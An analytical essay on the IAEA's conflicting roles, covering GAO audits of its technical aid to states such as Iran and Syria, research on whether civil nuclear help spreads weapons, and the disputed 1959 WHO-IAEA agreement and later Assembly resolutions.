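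GAO found that in 2007 the IAEA gave $6.7 million to 17 states and territories that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, under which a country declares all its nuclear material for inspection. Thirteen had been parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for longer than the 18 months it allows for concluding such an agreement, most of them for over a decade. States and territories without an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities, received 46 per cent of that year's assistance. IAEA officials wanted every country to accept the protocol, but the agency did not use its aid to persuade them. When the United States pays its share, it asks the agency to take safeguards status into account. Agency officials said they could not do so unless member states told them to.

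The official in charge of technical cooperation told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. She thought it more important to involve as many states as possible than to exclude some for political reasons, and said that any decision to limit a member's participation belonged to the Board. Her remark describes a rule, though critics can easily read it as indifference to proliferation. The programme's guiding principles forbid political or military conditions that the Statute does not contain. An official who ranked members by trustworthiness would be making a judgement that the governments had reserved for themselves.

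The US State Department defended the rule even though the United States was helping to pay for aid to countries under American sanctions. GAO asked Congress to consider withholding a share of the US contribution equal to what the listed countries received, as the United States already did for most projects in Cuba. The department strongly opposed this, arguing that withholding would stop no projects, because the fund pools all contributions, and that it would "anger states in the developing world", according to Arms Control Today's *GAO Details Nuclear Aid to Terrorism Sponsors*. It also told the auditors that paying in full helped to maintain international support for safeguards. The largest donor therefore accepted unconditional aid partly to protect inspection, which it cared a great deal about.

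### Judging projects by their titles

GAO had already criticised the programme in 1997, and the United States had responded by having its nuclear weapons laboratories review proposed projects for proliferation risk. Between 1998 and 2006 the laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals, but for 1,519 of them, or 97 per cent, they had only the project's title.

U.S. reviewers flagged 43 of 1,565 proposals as possibly risky or as needing more information, on subjects such as power reactors, research reactors and handling nuclear fuel. The IAEA approved at least 34 of the 43. The secretariat turned down three, the Board turned down one, and GAO did not establish what happened to the other five. The number flagged is a poor measure of how much dangerous help the agency gave, because someone who sees only a title will miss risky projects with harmless names and may flag harmless ones with worrying names.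 The 34 approvals are also hard to interpret. The State Department could document how it had responded to only one of the 43 warnings, so it is unclear whether the IAEA dismissed American concerns or never heard them.

(The department had cut the relevant office from 14 posts to five in 2005. A government that complains about weak international oversight can be quite careless about its own.)

The IAEA had much better evidence, the results of its Safeguards Department's reviews, but would not share it. Its officials declined even to tell GAO how many proposals the department had identified as potentially risky. GAO therefore drew no conclusion about whether the internal check worked. The State Department claimed that the agency had adequate safeguards against misuse and that nobody had shown that a project in the four listed countries had helped a weapons programme. GAO replied that the State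 Department lacked the information to be so confident. Both were right on this point, since proof was lacking partly because outsiders could not see the evidence.

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Aloise, 2011), a GAO director's testimony to a House committee two years later, reported some improvement. Member states had received descriptions of proposals five weeks before the November 2010 meetings, instead of the usual two. An Energy Department official who coordinated the American reviews welcomed the extra time, but told GAO that the information was not significantly fuller or more useful. His department still considered the proposals insufficient to judge risk reliably. The IAEA had also cut the programme from 140 fields of activity to 30 and limited each country to eight active projects, which reduced the number of files to check.

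The status record for GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), with entries up to August 2013, is more positive. GAO marked its recommendation on sharing information as implemented after State Department officials said they were getting more information, and earlier. But GAO had also recommended that the IAEA share the results of its internal proliferation reviews, and it recorded no change on that point. In 2011, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to withhold money over aid to the listed countries, but Congress did not enact them.

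### Iran and Syria

The IAEA carried out both duties in Iran for several years. In September 2005 the Board determined that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The agency did not restrict technical cooperation with Iran until February 2007, 17 months later, and then only because of a UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear activities. IAEA officials told GAO that the Statute did not allow the secretariat to limit aid on its own authority, even to a state that the Board had found in violation.

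Between those two dates Iran asked for help with a heavy-water reactor that it was building near Arak. Heavy-water reactors are among the best for making weapons plutonium, but Iran said it wanted this one for medical isotopes. It titled the proposal "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor", and a reviewer who saw only the title might well have passed it. The secretariat approved the proposal for funding, but the United States and other governments objected, and the Board refused it.

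With Arak, the officials let the project through and the governments stopped it, whereas in nuclear safety the secretariat asked for stronger powers and governments refused. Arak is the best example in GAO's evidence of officials backing help that should have worried them. But GAO did not learn what the Safeguards Department had advised, or whether anyone had overruled it. The secretariat might have approved the proposal because promoters prevailed over inspectors, or because everyone judged a safety request on technical merit, as usual. It is also arguably reasonable to help a country make a reactor safer if it is going to build the reactor anyway.

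The State Department reported in 2007 that three of the agency's other projects in Iran concerned the operation and maintenance of the Bushehr power plant. It said that responsible members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, would have refused to sell Iran the same technology directly. The agency was therefore giving its members help that some of its largest donors would not have given themselves. This was one of the attractions of an international agency in the 1950s, and it is also what critics object to most.

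In 2008 Syria wanted the agency's help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the agency was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it would be inappropriate to block the study before the agency had verified the claims. The United States and several other countries called approval "wholly inappropriate" because Syria had not cooperated fully with investigators. The Board approved the project in November. The United States chose not to fight the decision after the agency assured it that officials would monitor the work closely and make sure that Syria used any equipment only as intended.

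ElBaradei had a fair point about allegations, since governments sometimes make false ones and an agency that cut off aid on suspicion would invite more. But his argument does not answer the complaint about cooperation. The inspectors knew whether Syria had answered their questions, even if they were unsure whether it had built a reactor. The agency could have delayed the study until Syria answered, which would have given it some leverage over a government that was holding back. The 1946 consultants might have seen an advantage in going ahead, because they thought visiting engineers would learn more than formal inspectors, but a study of whether and where to build a public power plant was unlikely to take anyone near a secret reactor.

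In both cases, adverse findings had little effect on aid, but neither case shows inspectors softening their findings. The Board declared Iran in breach while the agency had projects there, and the agency continued to investigate Syria while planning to assist it. A state that obstructs inspectors loses less if its projects continue, and this weakens oversight even when every inspector is honest and careful. Member states are mostly responsible, because they could have attached conditions to assistance and chose not to.

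### Whether the help leads to weapons

Analysts have proposed several ways civil nuclear work could lead to a bomb, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller groups under means, motivation and political cover in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). A civil programme trains scientists and provides plants that can make plutonium or enriched uranium. It may create a nuclear bureaucracy that lobbies for weapons to increase its own budget and prestige. It also gives a government an innocent explanation for buying equipment that would otherwise look military.

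The statistical study closest to the IAEA's own programme is *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow. Miller cites it for the finding that states are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they receive IAEA aid on the fuel cycle, the steps of producing reactor fuel and handling it after use. This finding is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because it concerns aid that bears directly on producing bomb material. It is not evidence against other kinds of aid, such as a project on tsetse flies.

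Here too, countries may have wanted weapons before they asked for help. Miller dates the start of Iran's weapons programme to its war with Iraq in the 1980s, some two decades before the Arak request. Five other countries (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors only after they had started to pursue weapons. Their civil energy programmes cannot have prompted the original decision, although they may have helped or disguised what followed.

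Other researchers have studied nuclear aid between individual states and reached conflicting results. Matthew Fuhrmann found that even routine civil cooperation agreements make proliferation more likely. Matthew Kroenig blames only sensitive assistance, such as exports of reprocessing technology. Philipp Bleek found support for neither claim, and in some of his models countries that received civil assistance were less likely to acquire weapons. He doubted that the aid caused this and suspected that he had left out some third factor. Since these researchers studied much the same history and disagree about whether aid raises or lowers the risk, the effect is probably small or depends heavily on what sort of aid they count. Very few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so a handful of doubtful classifications can change the result.

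In his own study, Miller counts a state as having a nuclear energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. He lists 28 states that had such a programme at some time between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons, including several in dangerous regions, such as Japan, Finland and both Germanys. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, seven did so without an energy programme. In only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) did the energy programme come first. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars dispute whether it intended to build a bomb.

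Counting countries does not give the probability of pursuing weapons, so Miller also compared countries with and without energy programmes year by year from 1954 to 2000. He found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons or, if already pursuing them, to succeed. With so few cases, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that power reactors commonly lead to bombs.

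He attributes the result to two political restraints, one of which is exposure. A country that announces an energy programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, trades with foreign firms that they can watch, and usually has to accept safeguards on its plants. A government that wants to avoid notice is better off without an energy programme. Iraq rebuilt its weapons effort largely unseen after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme there, and thought that Iraq would depend critically on a foreign supplier for a large reactor. Israel and North Korea also hid important plants in their early years.

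The other restraint is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller was writing, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that relies on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions, so trade was a useful tool for governments that wanted to stop proliferation. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly prevented exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got the supplier to tighten safeguards.

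Miller's argument gives the dual mandate some support, because an agency that helps states build declared reactors increases the share of nuclear activity that its inspectors can see. But Miller credits much of the effect to deliberate pressure by governments, above all the United States, and an agency that treats all members alike cannot exert that pressure. He also does not test IAEA assistance, most of which has nothing to do with power reactors. His result is compatible with Brown and Kaplow's, because fuel-cycle skills could make weapons easier to build even if power reactors alone do not lead countries to want them.

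### Yugoslavia's missing scientists

Jacques Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, disputes the assumption in most of this research that a country acquires whatever capability its donors hand over. Donors often fail to pass on the knowledge that comes from hands-on work, and recipients may lack organisations able to use what they receive. Foreign contacts also change what scientists want. Scientists with international reputations have good reason to avoid years of secret work that they cannot publish and that their colleagues abroad find dishonourable. They can also complain more safely because they have friends abroad, and they can leave.

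Hymans chose Yugoslavia under Tito as a hard test. It had a fast-growing economy, a large army and a government that eventually wanted a bomb, and it received an unusually large amount of nuclear help from both sides in the Cold War. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to build it a 6.5-megawatt research reactor and hand over the fuel without conditions. In 1960 the United States offered another research reactor and $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norway trained its scientists in reprocessing from 1962. Most of this aid came from individual governments, but by 1981 Yugoslavia also ranked seventh in total technical assistance received from the IAEA.

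In 1966 Yugoslav scientists extracted their first small quantities of plutonium. In 1974 Tito ordered a weapons project, which continued until 1987 and achieved nothing. Hymans argues that the nuclear programme had been deteriorating for years before the order, partly because of foreign help.

The aid included fellowships abroad, and many of the best young scientists who received them never returned. One senior physicist, Dragoljub Jovanović, fell out with the head of the main nuclear institute and advised his most gifted students to leave the country while they were young. Several of them, including his own son, used the fellowships to reach North America and stayed there for their whole careers. Without the fellowships they probably could not have left, because Yugoslavia strictly controlled emigration. The theorist Vladimir Glaser came home from studying in Germany and then left for a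 permanent post at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. When Yugoslavia withdrew from CERN in 1961, chiefly over money, it also complained about Yugoslavs who would not come back.

These losses were few. During the 1950s Yugoslavia sent 440 scientists abroad for specialised training, and most of them returned. Hymans argues that the country had so few scientists of international quality that losing even a few did serious damage, and that some of those who returned did so because they could not find good jobs in the West. Jovan Jovanovich, a physicist who had left in 1955, wanted to return but decided against it because he saw that people who had learned a lot abroad were not getting leading jobs.

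Hymans names bad organisation and management as the main cause of the Yugoslav programme's failure, and does not claim that the country would have got the bomb without aid. His theory applies best to small, badly run programmes in developing countries. It applies less well to India and China, which have enough scientists to absorb the losses. Scientists can also bring home secrets, as the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan did when he returned to Pakistan with what he had learned as a spy in the Netherlands. And Yugoslavia did learn to extract plutonium with foreign help, so aid spread capability there even though the state could not use it.

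Still, his argument complicates one of GAO's criticisms. The auditors faulted the IAEA for not tracking whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work in their home countries. In 2011 the agency set up a voluntary electronic system for staying in touch with them. GAO saw fellows the agency had lost track of as a possible proliferation risk. On Hymans's account, a fellow who has settled in Chicago is a loss to any weapons programme at home, and the worrying case is a talented scientist who returned to a government that knows how to use him.

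### Whether helping makes inspectors lenient

Research on whether civil nuclear help spreads weapons capability cannot settle the complaint that inspectors were lenient. If Brown and Kaplow are right, the agency's fuel-cycle projects made weapons more likely. That would be a serious charge against promotion, but it would be just as serious if a separate aid agency had run the projects and an independent inspectorate had checked them. If Hymans and Miller are right that civil help often does little to spread weapons, the inspectors might still have been protecting the countries their colleagues were helping.

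GAO, Miller and Hymans did not set out to compare how strictly the agency treated states with many projects and states with few. The cases in GAO's figures do not suggest favouritism. Iran received the most technical cooperation of any country on the terrorism list, and the Board found it in breach. Syria received the second most, and the agency investigated it. Pakistan received more than either, but it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had not promised to open its whole programme to inspectors. Three countries are far too few to rule out subtler effects, such as inspectors asking fewer questions or taking longer to report a suspicion.

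The internal reviews would be a better place to look. Since 2004 the Safeguards Department has given its opinion on projects that another department wants to carry out, and the Director General is responsible for both departments. If the wish to assist overrides the duty to inspect, the reviews should include projects that inspectors opposed and the secretariat backed anyway. Arak may or may not be one of them. The files contain details that member states gave the IAEA in confidence, but the agency could publish the number of objections and their outcomes without naming countries.

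## The 1959 agreement between the WHO and the IAEA

The WHO is the natural body to check what the IAEA, which promotes nuclear power, concludes about the harm from radiation, because the WHO has no nuclear projects to protect and does not answer to the IAEA's Director General. Critics say the WHO gave up this independence on 28 May 1959, when the World Health Assembly approved an agreement with the IAEA as resolution WHA12.40. Most of the agreement's thirteen short articles cover matters such as observers at meetings, staff exchanges and shared offices. The dispute is about four passages, especially one sentence on consulting before new work begins.

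### The disputed passages

In Article I(2), the WHO recognises that the IAEA has "the primary responsibility" for encouraging, assisting and coordinating research on atomic energy for peaceful uses, along with its development and practical application. This is "without prejudice" to the WHO's right to concern itself with international health work, "including research, in all its aspects". A new reactor design therefore falls to the IAEA, and a study of cancer falls to the WHO even if reactors are the suspected cause. The IAEA does not acknowledge in return that the WHO has primary responsibility for the effects of radiation on health. It agrees only that the WHO keeps its right to work on them.

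The consultation clause, Article I(3), has caused most of the trouble. It applies whenever either body proposes to start a programme or activity on a subject in which the other "has or may have a substantial interest". The body with the proposal "shall consult the other with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The agreement has no rule for what happens if the two fail to agree: no arbitrator, deadline or penalty. The WHO can ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions on legal questions, but its agreement with the UN excludes questions about its relations with the UN's specialised agencies. (The IAEA is technically not a specialised agency, so lawyers could argue about that as well.)

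Under Article III, the two secretariats must keep each other "fully informed" of planned work that may interest both. But neither has to hand over information if, in its own judgement, this would break a confidence or "otherwise interfere with the orderly conduct of its operations". This exception covers only what the two bodies pass to each other and doesn't limit what the WHO may tell the public, though some critics treat it as a gag on the WHO. The more realistic danger is that the IAEA, which receives confidential information from governments, could refuse to give the WHO measurements it needed for a study. An agency with inspectors inside nuclear plants does need some protection of this kind, but the IAEA alone would judge what interferes with its "orderly conduct", a phrase that could cover almost anything.

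Under Article XII, either body can ask for a revision. If they cannot agree on one, either can end the agreement on 31 December of any year by giving notice by 30 June. The WHO would therefore have to propose a revision and fail to get it before it could leave, although people often describe the article as a right to leave on six months' notice. This is a fairly weak obstacle, because the IAEA could keep the WHO in the agreement only by accepting changes or dragging out the talks. It could drag them out because the article does not define when talks have failed.

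### How the WHO's other agreements compare

The WHO prints the 1959 agreement in its *Basic Documents*, in a chapter of agreements with other bodies that opens with the *Agreement between the World Health Organization and the Pan American Health Organization*. The useful comparisons are with the WHO's agreements with the UN bodies for labour (ILO), food and agriculture (FAO), education and science (UNESCO), farm finance (IFAD) and industrial development (UNIDO).

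| Partner and year | Duty to consult | How the WHO can leave |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, 1948 | Regularly, on matters of common interest | End of any year if revision talks fail; notice by 30 September |
| FAO, 1948 | Regularly, on matters of common interest | No exit clause |
| UNESCO, 1948 | As above, and before new work if it is unclear whose job it is | End of any year if revision talks fail; notice by 30 September |
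| IAEA, 1959 | As above, and before any new work in which the other has or may have a substantial interest | End of any year if revision talks fail; notice by 30 June |
| IFAD, 1980 | Keep each other regularly informed | Six months' notice at any time |
| UNIDO, 1989 | Regularly, on matters of common interest | End of any year; notice by 30 June |

The phrase that alarms critics most, about adjusting the matter "by mutual agreement", appears word for word in the WHO's 1948 agreement with UNESCO. Both agreements also give one side "primary responsibility" without prejudice to the other's rights. In 1948 that side was the WHO, which was primarily responsible for encouraging research in health and medicine. The drafters of the 1959 text seem to have reused this wording but made the duty to consult much broader. UNESCO and the WHO must consult before new work only "in case of doubt" about who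 is responsible for it, whereas the WHO and the IAEA must do so whenever the other might have a substantial interest. The words that alarm critics most are standard, but none of the other five agreements requires consultation so broadly.

The ILO, FAO, UNESCO and UNIDO agreements all provide for "the fullest and promptest exchange" of information and documents, subject to arrangements for confidential material. The 1959 IAEA agreement omits this provision and adds the broad exemption in Article III, so the critics' complaint about secrecy has some basis in the wording.

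### A study of cancer near reactors

If the WHO wanted to study whether people living near nuclear power stations get cancer more often than similar people elsewhere, it would need records from national cancer registries and estimates of the doses people received. It would also have to decide how far from each reactor to look and whether to include people with very small doses. Article I(2) allows the WHO to do this study because it is health research. The IAEA has a substantial interest in the result, so the consultation clause applies.

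If the clause is a veto, the WHO must send the IAEA its plan for the study and wait for consent. The IAEA could stop the study by never replying. It could also insist on leaving out everyone who received less than a certain dose, which might exclude most of the people in the study and make a modest increase in cancer impossible to detect. The WHO would then have to accept the change or abandon the project.

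If the clause is a duty to consult, the WHO must still send the IAEA the plan before starting the study, listen to objections and make an honest attempt to meet them, perhaps through one of the joint committees that Article V allows. But if the IAEA wants to exclude low doses and the WHO's epidemiologists think this would ruin the study, the WHO can explain its reasons and begin.

If the clause is only a courtesy, a letter announcing the study would be enough, and the WHO would break no obligation by not sending one.

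On its wording, the clause is clearly best read as a duty to consult. The word "shall" makes consultation more than a courtesy. There are more objections to reading the clause as a veto. "With a view to" describes the purpose of the consultation, and the drafters could easily have written that neither body may proceed without the other's approval if they had wanted to require consent. A power to stop a health study would also prejudice the right to do health research that Article I(2) protects. And the clause binds both sides equally, so if it gave the IAEA a veto, it would also give the WHO a veto over IAEA work on radiotherapy, food irradiation or dose limits.

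The duty to consult could still give the IAEA considerable influence without a veto. The IAEA would learn of the study before it began and could raise doubts about it with governments that sit on the WHO's Executive Board. It might also decline to share dose data. Consultation takes time, and a WHO official who foresaw an argument might pick a less contentious subject. The WHO's other agreements would give an interested party fewer opportunities for such influence.

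### The WHO's work on radiation before and after 1959

In the early 1950s many experts wanted the WHO to lead on radiation protection. An international congress of radiologists recommended this in 1950, and specialists repeated the request at a 1953 meeting of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the expert body that recommends dose limits. Austria then formally asked the WHO to set exposure rules for workers and the public. In January 1954 a report prepared for the WHO concluded that a body like the WHO should make rules binding on all member states, including rules to protect people living near nuclear installations.

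At the Executive Board that month, an American member, H. Hyde, and one of his colleagues called the proposal an overreach. Part of the problem was legal, since the WHO's constitution lets it issue binding regulations on only five subjects, and radiation is not one of them. Marcolino Candau, the Brazilian doctor who was then Director-General, answered that the constitution also allows the WHO to draw up conventions on any matter within its competence. No convention on radiation followed. Americans were therefore already resisting a strong WHO role more than three years before the IAEA opened and five years before the agreement.

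The WHO kept working on the subject on a small scale. In the 1950s it appointed an officer at headquarters to advise the Director-General on protecting people exposed to radiation, according to Rentetzi's *The Global Experiment* (2022). In 1955 it ran its first international course for radiation safety specialists in Stockholm with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made America's nuclear weapons. In 1956 the Assembly recognised radiation protection as a public health problem, and the WHO took on training, the collection of medical information and help with standards.

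Nuclear institutions could influence the WHO's radiation work without a treaty, through their data and their connections with scientists. American scientists had much of the data on what radiation did to people, and some of it was secret. When the WHO set up a group in 1959 to study heredity in places with high natural radiation, its chairman was James Neel, who had helped to found the American-run commission that studied the survivors of the atomic bombs. The group relied on data from an Atomic Energy Commission study of fallout. Lowry Dobson, who directed the WHO's radiation work from 1958 to 1967, also had connections with that commission. The field was small, and people moved easily between its institutions. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert chaired the ICRP from 1956 to 1962 and, for two of those years, also chaired UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation.

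The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the text of the agreement on 18 September 1958, eight months before the Assembly voted. The version in the IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958) already contains the final wording of Article I, and the Board recommended letting its Director General make only editorial changes, with the consent of his WHO counterpart. The document does not show which side wanted the broad consultation clause. That autumn John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged the IAEA's General Conference to have the agency set worldwide radiation safety standards. The WHO had been collecting national rules since 1955 with much the same aim.

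In 1963 the IAEA was planning a panel on the doses that the public might acceptably receive after a reactor accident. Letters in the IAEA's archive in Vienna show that Candau, the head of the WHO, protested to the agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund. Candau called it "particularly inappropriate" for recommendations on public exposure "to be promulgated by an atomic energy agency". He also argued that developing countries should not repeat the mistake of countries that had made the people promoting atomic energy responsible for public health. Critics of the dual mandate make the same case today, and Candau made it four years after the agreement that supposedly silenced the WHO.

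IAEA officials thought that the WHO could not do the agency's work on radiation, but admitted among themselves that the WHO's name on joint standards gave the standards legitimacy, especially in hospitals. They also feared losing almost $1.4 million in 1964, about 60 per cent of what the IAEA received from the UN's main technical assistance fund, if the WHO took over projects in medicine and health protection and encroached on other fields. Candau listed health meetings in Korea, Senegal, Tunisia, Nigeria and Pakistan that the IAEA had budgeted for but that he thought belonged to the WHO.

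Each body complained that the other planned meetings without consulting it, so neither treated the consultation clause as a veto. Yet Candau was losing influence. By the early 1960s the WHO's practical work on radiation had narrowed largely to medical equipment and hospitals, while the IAEA sent experts around the world to help governments write radiation rules. The WHO was under real pressure, but the letters and committee records suggest that it came mostly through American money, shared experts and the IAEA's greater interest in the subject, rather than through the clause.

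### The campaign and the WHO's reply

The agreement attracted little attention until the Chernobyl accident of 1986, according to an article by the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Anti-nuclear groups then began to blame it for what they saw as the WHO's silence on radiation. In March 2000 the American group Nuclear Information and Resource Service made this case in *Conflicting Mandates, Co-Opted Studies* and called for two amendments. The first would remove a requirement that the IAEA agree to any WHO programme on the health effects of nuclear energy, but the agreement, on its most natural reading, contains no such requirement. The second would stop either body from withholding information about health or environmental risks, which would repair a real weakness in Article III.

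NIRS also argued that the IAEA should not assess the health effects of nuclear energy, because its Statute does not provide for such studies and an agency that promotes nuclear energy has an inherent conflict of interest in conducting them. This is a better argument than the one about the veto, but it calls for a different remedy, because the IAEA could go on publishing estimates of harm even if the WHO left the 1959 agreement.

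Oliver Tickell, a British environmental writer, brought the dispute to a wider public in The Guardian (2009) on the agreement's fiftieth anniversary. He claimed that the agreement gave the IAEA "an effective veto" over any WHO action related to nuclear power. He conceded that the language looks evenhanded but argued from its effects, chiefly disputes about Chernobyl. One concerned the unpublished proceedings of a 1995 conference, which Tickell places in Geneva and NIRS places in Vienna. He also pointed to the duty to consult on statistical projects, because radiation epidemiology depends on statistics. But the WHO made the same commitment, in almost the same words, to the ILO, FAO, UNESCO and UNIDO.

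From April 2007 a coalition called Independent WHO kept up what it called a Hippocratic vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva. A protester with a placard stood there every working day from 8 am to 6 pm, and more than 300 people took a turn over seven years, according to Boyer's *At atom's mercy*. Boyer writes that the agreement stops the WHO from reporting diseases caused by radiation. This goes too far, since even NIRS acknowledged that the WHO had released many documents on the damage to health from Chernobyl. The vigils have since ended, but critics still make the charge. In March 2024 the campaigner Linda Pentz Gunter wrote that the IAEA "effectively has a gag order" on the WHO. In *A spy in Vienna*, she also described the WHO as subordinate to the IAEA on radiation and health.

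The WHO denies this. In a February 2001 statement on its website, quoted by the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, it said that the agreement did not put either organisation under the other's control, and that both kept their independence and constitutional responsibilities. This is an accurate account of the text, but it does not address the subtler complaint that regular consultation with a promoter might affect which studies the WHO's own staff think worth proposing.

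The foundation replies that the two can never cooperate as equals because one serves public health and the other an industry. But organisations with opposed interests can hold equal rights under an agreement, and often sign one because their interests are opposed. The article also wrongly places UNSCEAR under the IAEA, a common mistake in this literature. UNSCEAR is a separate committee that reports to the UN General Assembly. The article's quotation from Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, is more telling. Horton wrote in 2014 that on Chernobyl and Fukushima "the truth may not have been fully told", and he held the WHO responsible for finding that truth, however uncomfortable it was for member states or related agencies. In criticising the WHO, he assumes that it is free to act.

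### Whether the clause has ever stopped a study

Proof of a veto would consist of a WHO proposal, a letter in which the IAEA withheld its agreement under Article I(3), and a WHO decision to drop the proposal for that reason. NIRS, Tickell and the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung produce no such documents. Candau's correspondence of 1963 and 1964, the fullest known record of a quarrel between the two secretariats, contains much irritation but no refusal by the IAEA under Article I(3).

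The campaigners' most specific case is Keith Baverstock, a British radiation scientist who worked for the WHO's European office from 1991 to 2003. Tickell writes that the WHO sacked him after he told his managers that new evidence from nuclear test veterans, and from soldiers exposed to depleted uranium, showed that the standard models understated the danger of radiation. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung says he left because the WHO censored and vilified him. He published his paper in a peer-reviewed journal in 2005. If either account is fair, the WHO treated him badly. But both describe a dispute between Baverstock and the WHO, and neither mentions an objection from the IAEA. Governments whose armies use depleted uranium had at least as much reason to dislike his findings as the nuclear industry did.

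Tickell's answer is that the agreement created a "mindset" in the WHO. Officials who censor themselves leave no letters, so the absence of a documented veto cannot refute him. But his theory can be checked, because if the agreement made the WHO timid, the WHO should have been bolder on kinds of radiation in which the IAEA has little or no interest.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *Radiation and health*, a World Health Assembly resolution adopted in May 2026, governments praised the WHO's "international leadership" on non-ionising radiation, such as ultraviolet light and radio waves. The IAEA is largely absent from this part of the field, so the praise fits Tickell's theory, but it would fit just as well if the WHO had sensibly left other work to an agency with more money and specialists. The WHO's record on nuclear weapons is evidence against the theory. Article I(2) gives the IAEA primary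 responsibility only for peaceful uses, so the agreement should have had little effect on work on nuclear weapons. The WHO did publish reports on nuclear war or nuclear weapons in 1983, 1987 and 1993, but then nothing more for over thirty years. *The WHO Resolution on the Effects of Nuclear War on Public Health* adds that the WHO's mandate for this work expired routinely in 2020. At least some of the WHO's silence on radiation therefore had nothing to do with the IAEA.

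### Staff, money and governments

A more mundane explanation is that the WHO did little on radiation because it had few people for it and its members did not want more. The WHO began with one radiation adviser at headquarters, and radiation has always been a small part of its work, which covers every disease. The IAEA budgeted €139 million for nuclear safety and security in 2026. Given this difference in resources, governments and journalists would turn to the IAEA after an accident even if the 1959 agreement did not exist.

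The Assembly's record also suggests limited interest. The 2026 resolution lists nine earlier resolutions on the WHO's role in radiation, adopted between 1960 and 2025. They concern medical uses, emergencies, ultraviolet light, radon and nuclear war, and none, as the 2026 resolution describes them, is about people who live near ordinary nuclear plants. The list is incomplete, since it omits the 1980s resolutions that led to the reports on nuclear war. Still, a government that wanted the study of cancer near reactors could have proposed it in any of those years and forced the WHO to consult the IAEA publicly. A government could also have proposed leaving the agreement. Tickell admitted that the campaign had "struggled to win support" from member states.

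Campaigners tend to skip this question. Tickell and NIRS do not compare the WHO's radiation staff or spending before and after 1959. A sharp fall just after the agreement would support their case, while levels that were always low would weaken it.

Even if governments are to blame, the IAEA may share some responsibility. Many of the states that keep the WHO's budget tight also want nuclear power to expand. Because the IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and works on radiation and health, any finance ministry can refuse to fund the WHO's work on the same subject as duplication. The dual mandate could therefore weaken independent health research without anyone invoking the consultation clause.

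### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

Governments used the same argument in May 2025, though about nuclear war. Twelve countries, including the Marshall Islands, Kazakhstan and Samoa, proposed *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) to the World Health Assembly. Under the draft, the Director-General would update the reports of 1983, 1987 and 1993, cooperate with other UN bodies "in accordance with their respective mandates", and report on progress in 2029.

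The Assembly passed the resolution on 26 May after a heated debate. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, gives the vote as 84 to 14 with 28 abstentions, while *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), by IPPNW, the doctors' movement that campaigned for the resolution, gives 86 to 14. Russia and North Korea led the opposition. Britain, France and ten other European states also voted against, and India and Pakistan abstained. The British delegate, speaking for about 16 European states, said that no new study could change what everyone already knew about nuclear war, and that the WHO was short of money and would be duplicating a study ordered by the UN General Assembly. Delegates from Samoa and Algeria replied with accounts of illness that they attributed to nuclear tests.

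In Fletcher's account of the debate, nobody claims that the 1959 agreement stood in the way. The opponents were governments, several of them with nuclear weapons, and they lost. Nuclear war is an easy test for the WHO, because the IAEA's responsibility for peaceful uses of nuclear energy hardly touches it. But the result shows that a group of mostly small states can give the WHO an unwelcome task on radiation if they are willing to force a vote.

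A year later, on 23 May 2026, the Assembly adopted resolution WHA79.13, which covers radiation as a whole. The WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update 23 May 2026* (2026) called it the first resolution on radiation and health. The list of nine earlier resolutions shows that this is true only in the narrower sense that governments had not previously agreed on one approach to both ionising and non-ionising radiation. They affirmed the WHO's "principal role in providing guidance on radiation and health" and named the IAEA as one of several partners, including the FAO, UNSCEAR and the World Meteorological Organization.

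The resolution's phrase "principal role" does not formally conflict with the "primary responsibility" that the WHO conceded to the IAEA in 1959, because the first concerns guidance on health and the second concerns developing atomic energy. It adds the matching recognition of the WHO's role in health that Article I(2) lacked. But the WHO's members cannot amend an agreement with another organisation on their own, and their resolution does not mean that the IAEA has accepted the change. The two bodies can still disagree over dose limits for the public, which are both guidance on health and part of the safety standards that the IAEA's Statute authorises. Candau and Eklund were arguing about the same boundary in 1963.

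The resolution would also help the imaginary cancer study, because it asks the Director-General to keep promoting research on, and surveillance of, "radiation-related health outcomes". A WHO team could cite this request if the IAEA objected to its plan. The team would still have to consult the IAEA first, since the resolution does not change or mention the 1959 agreement.

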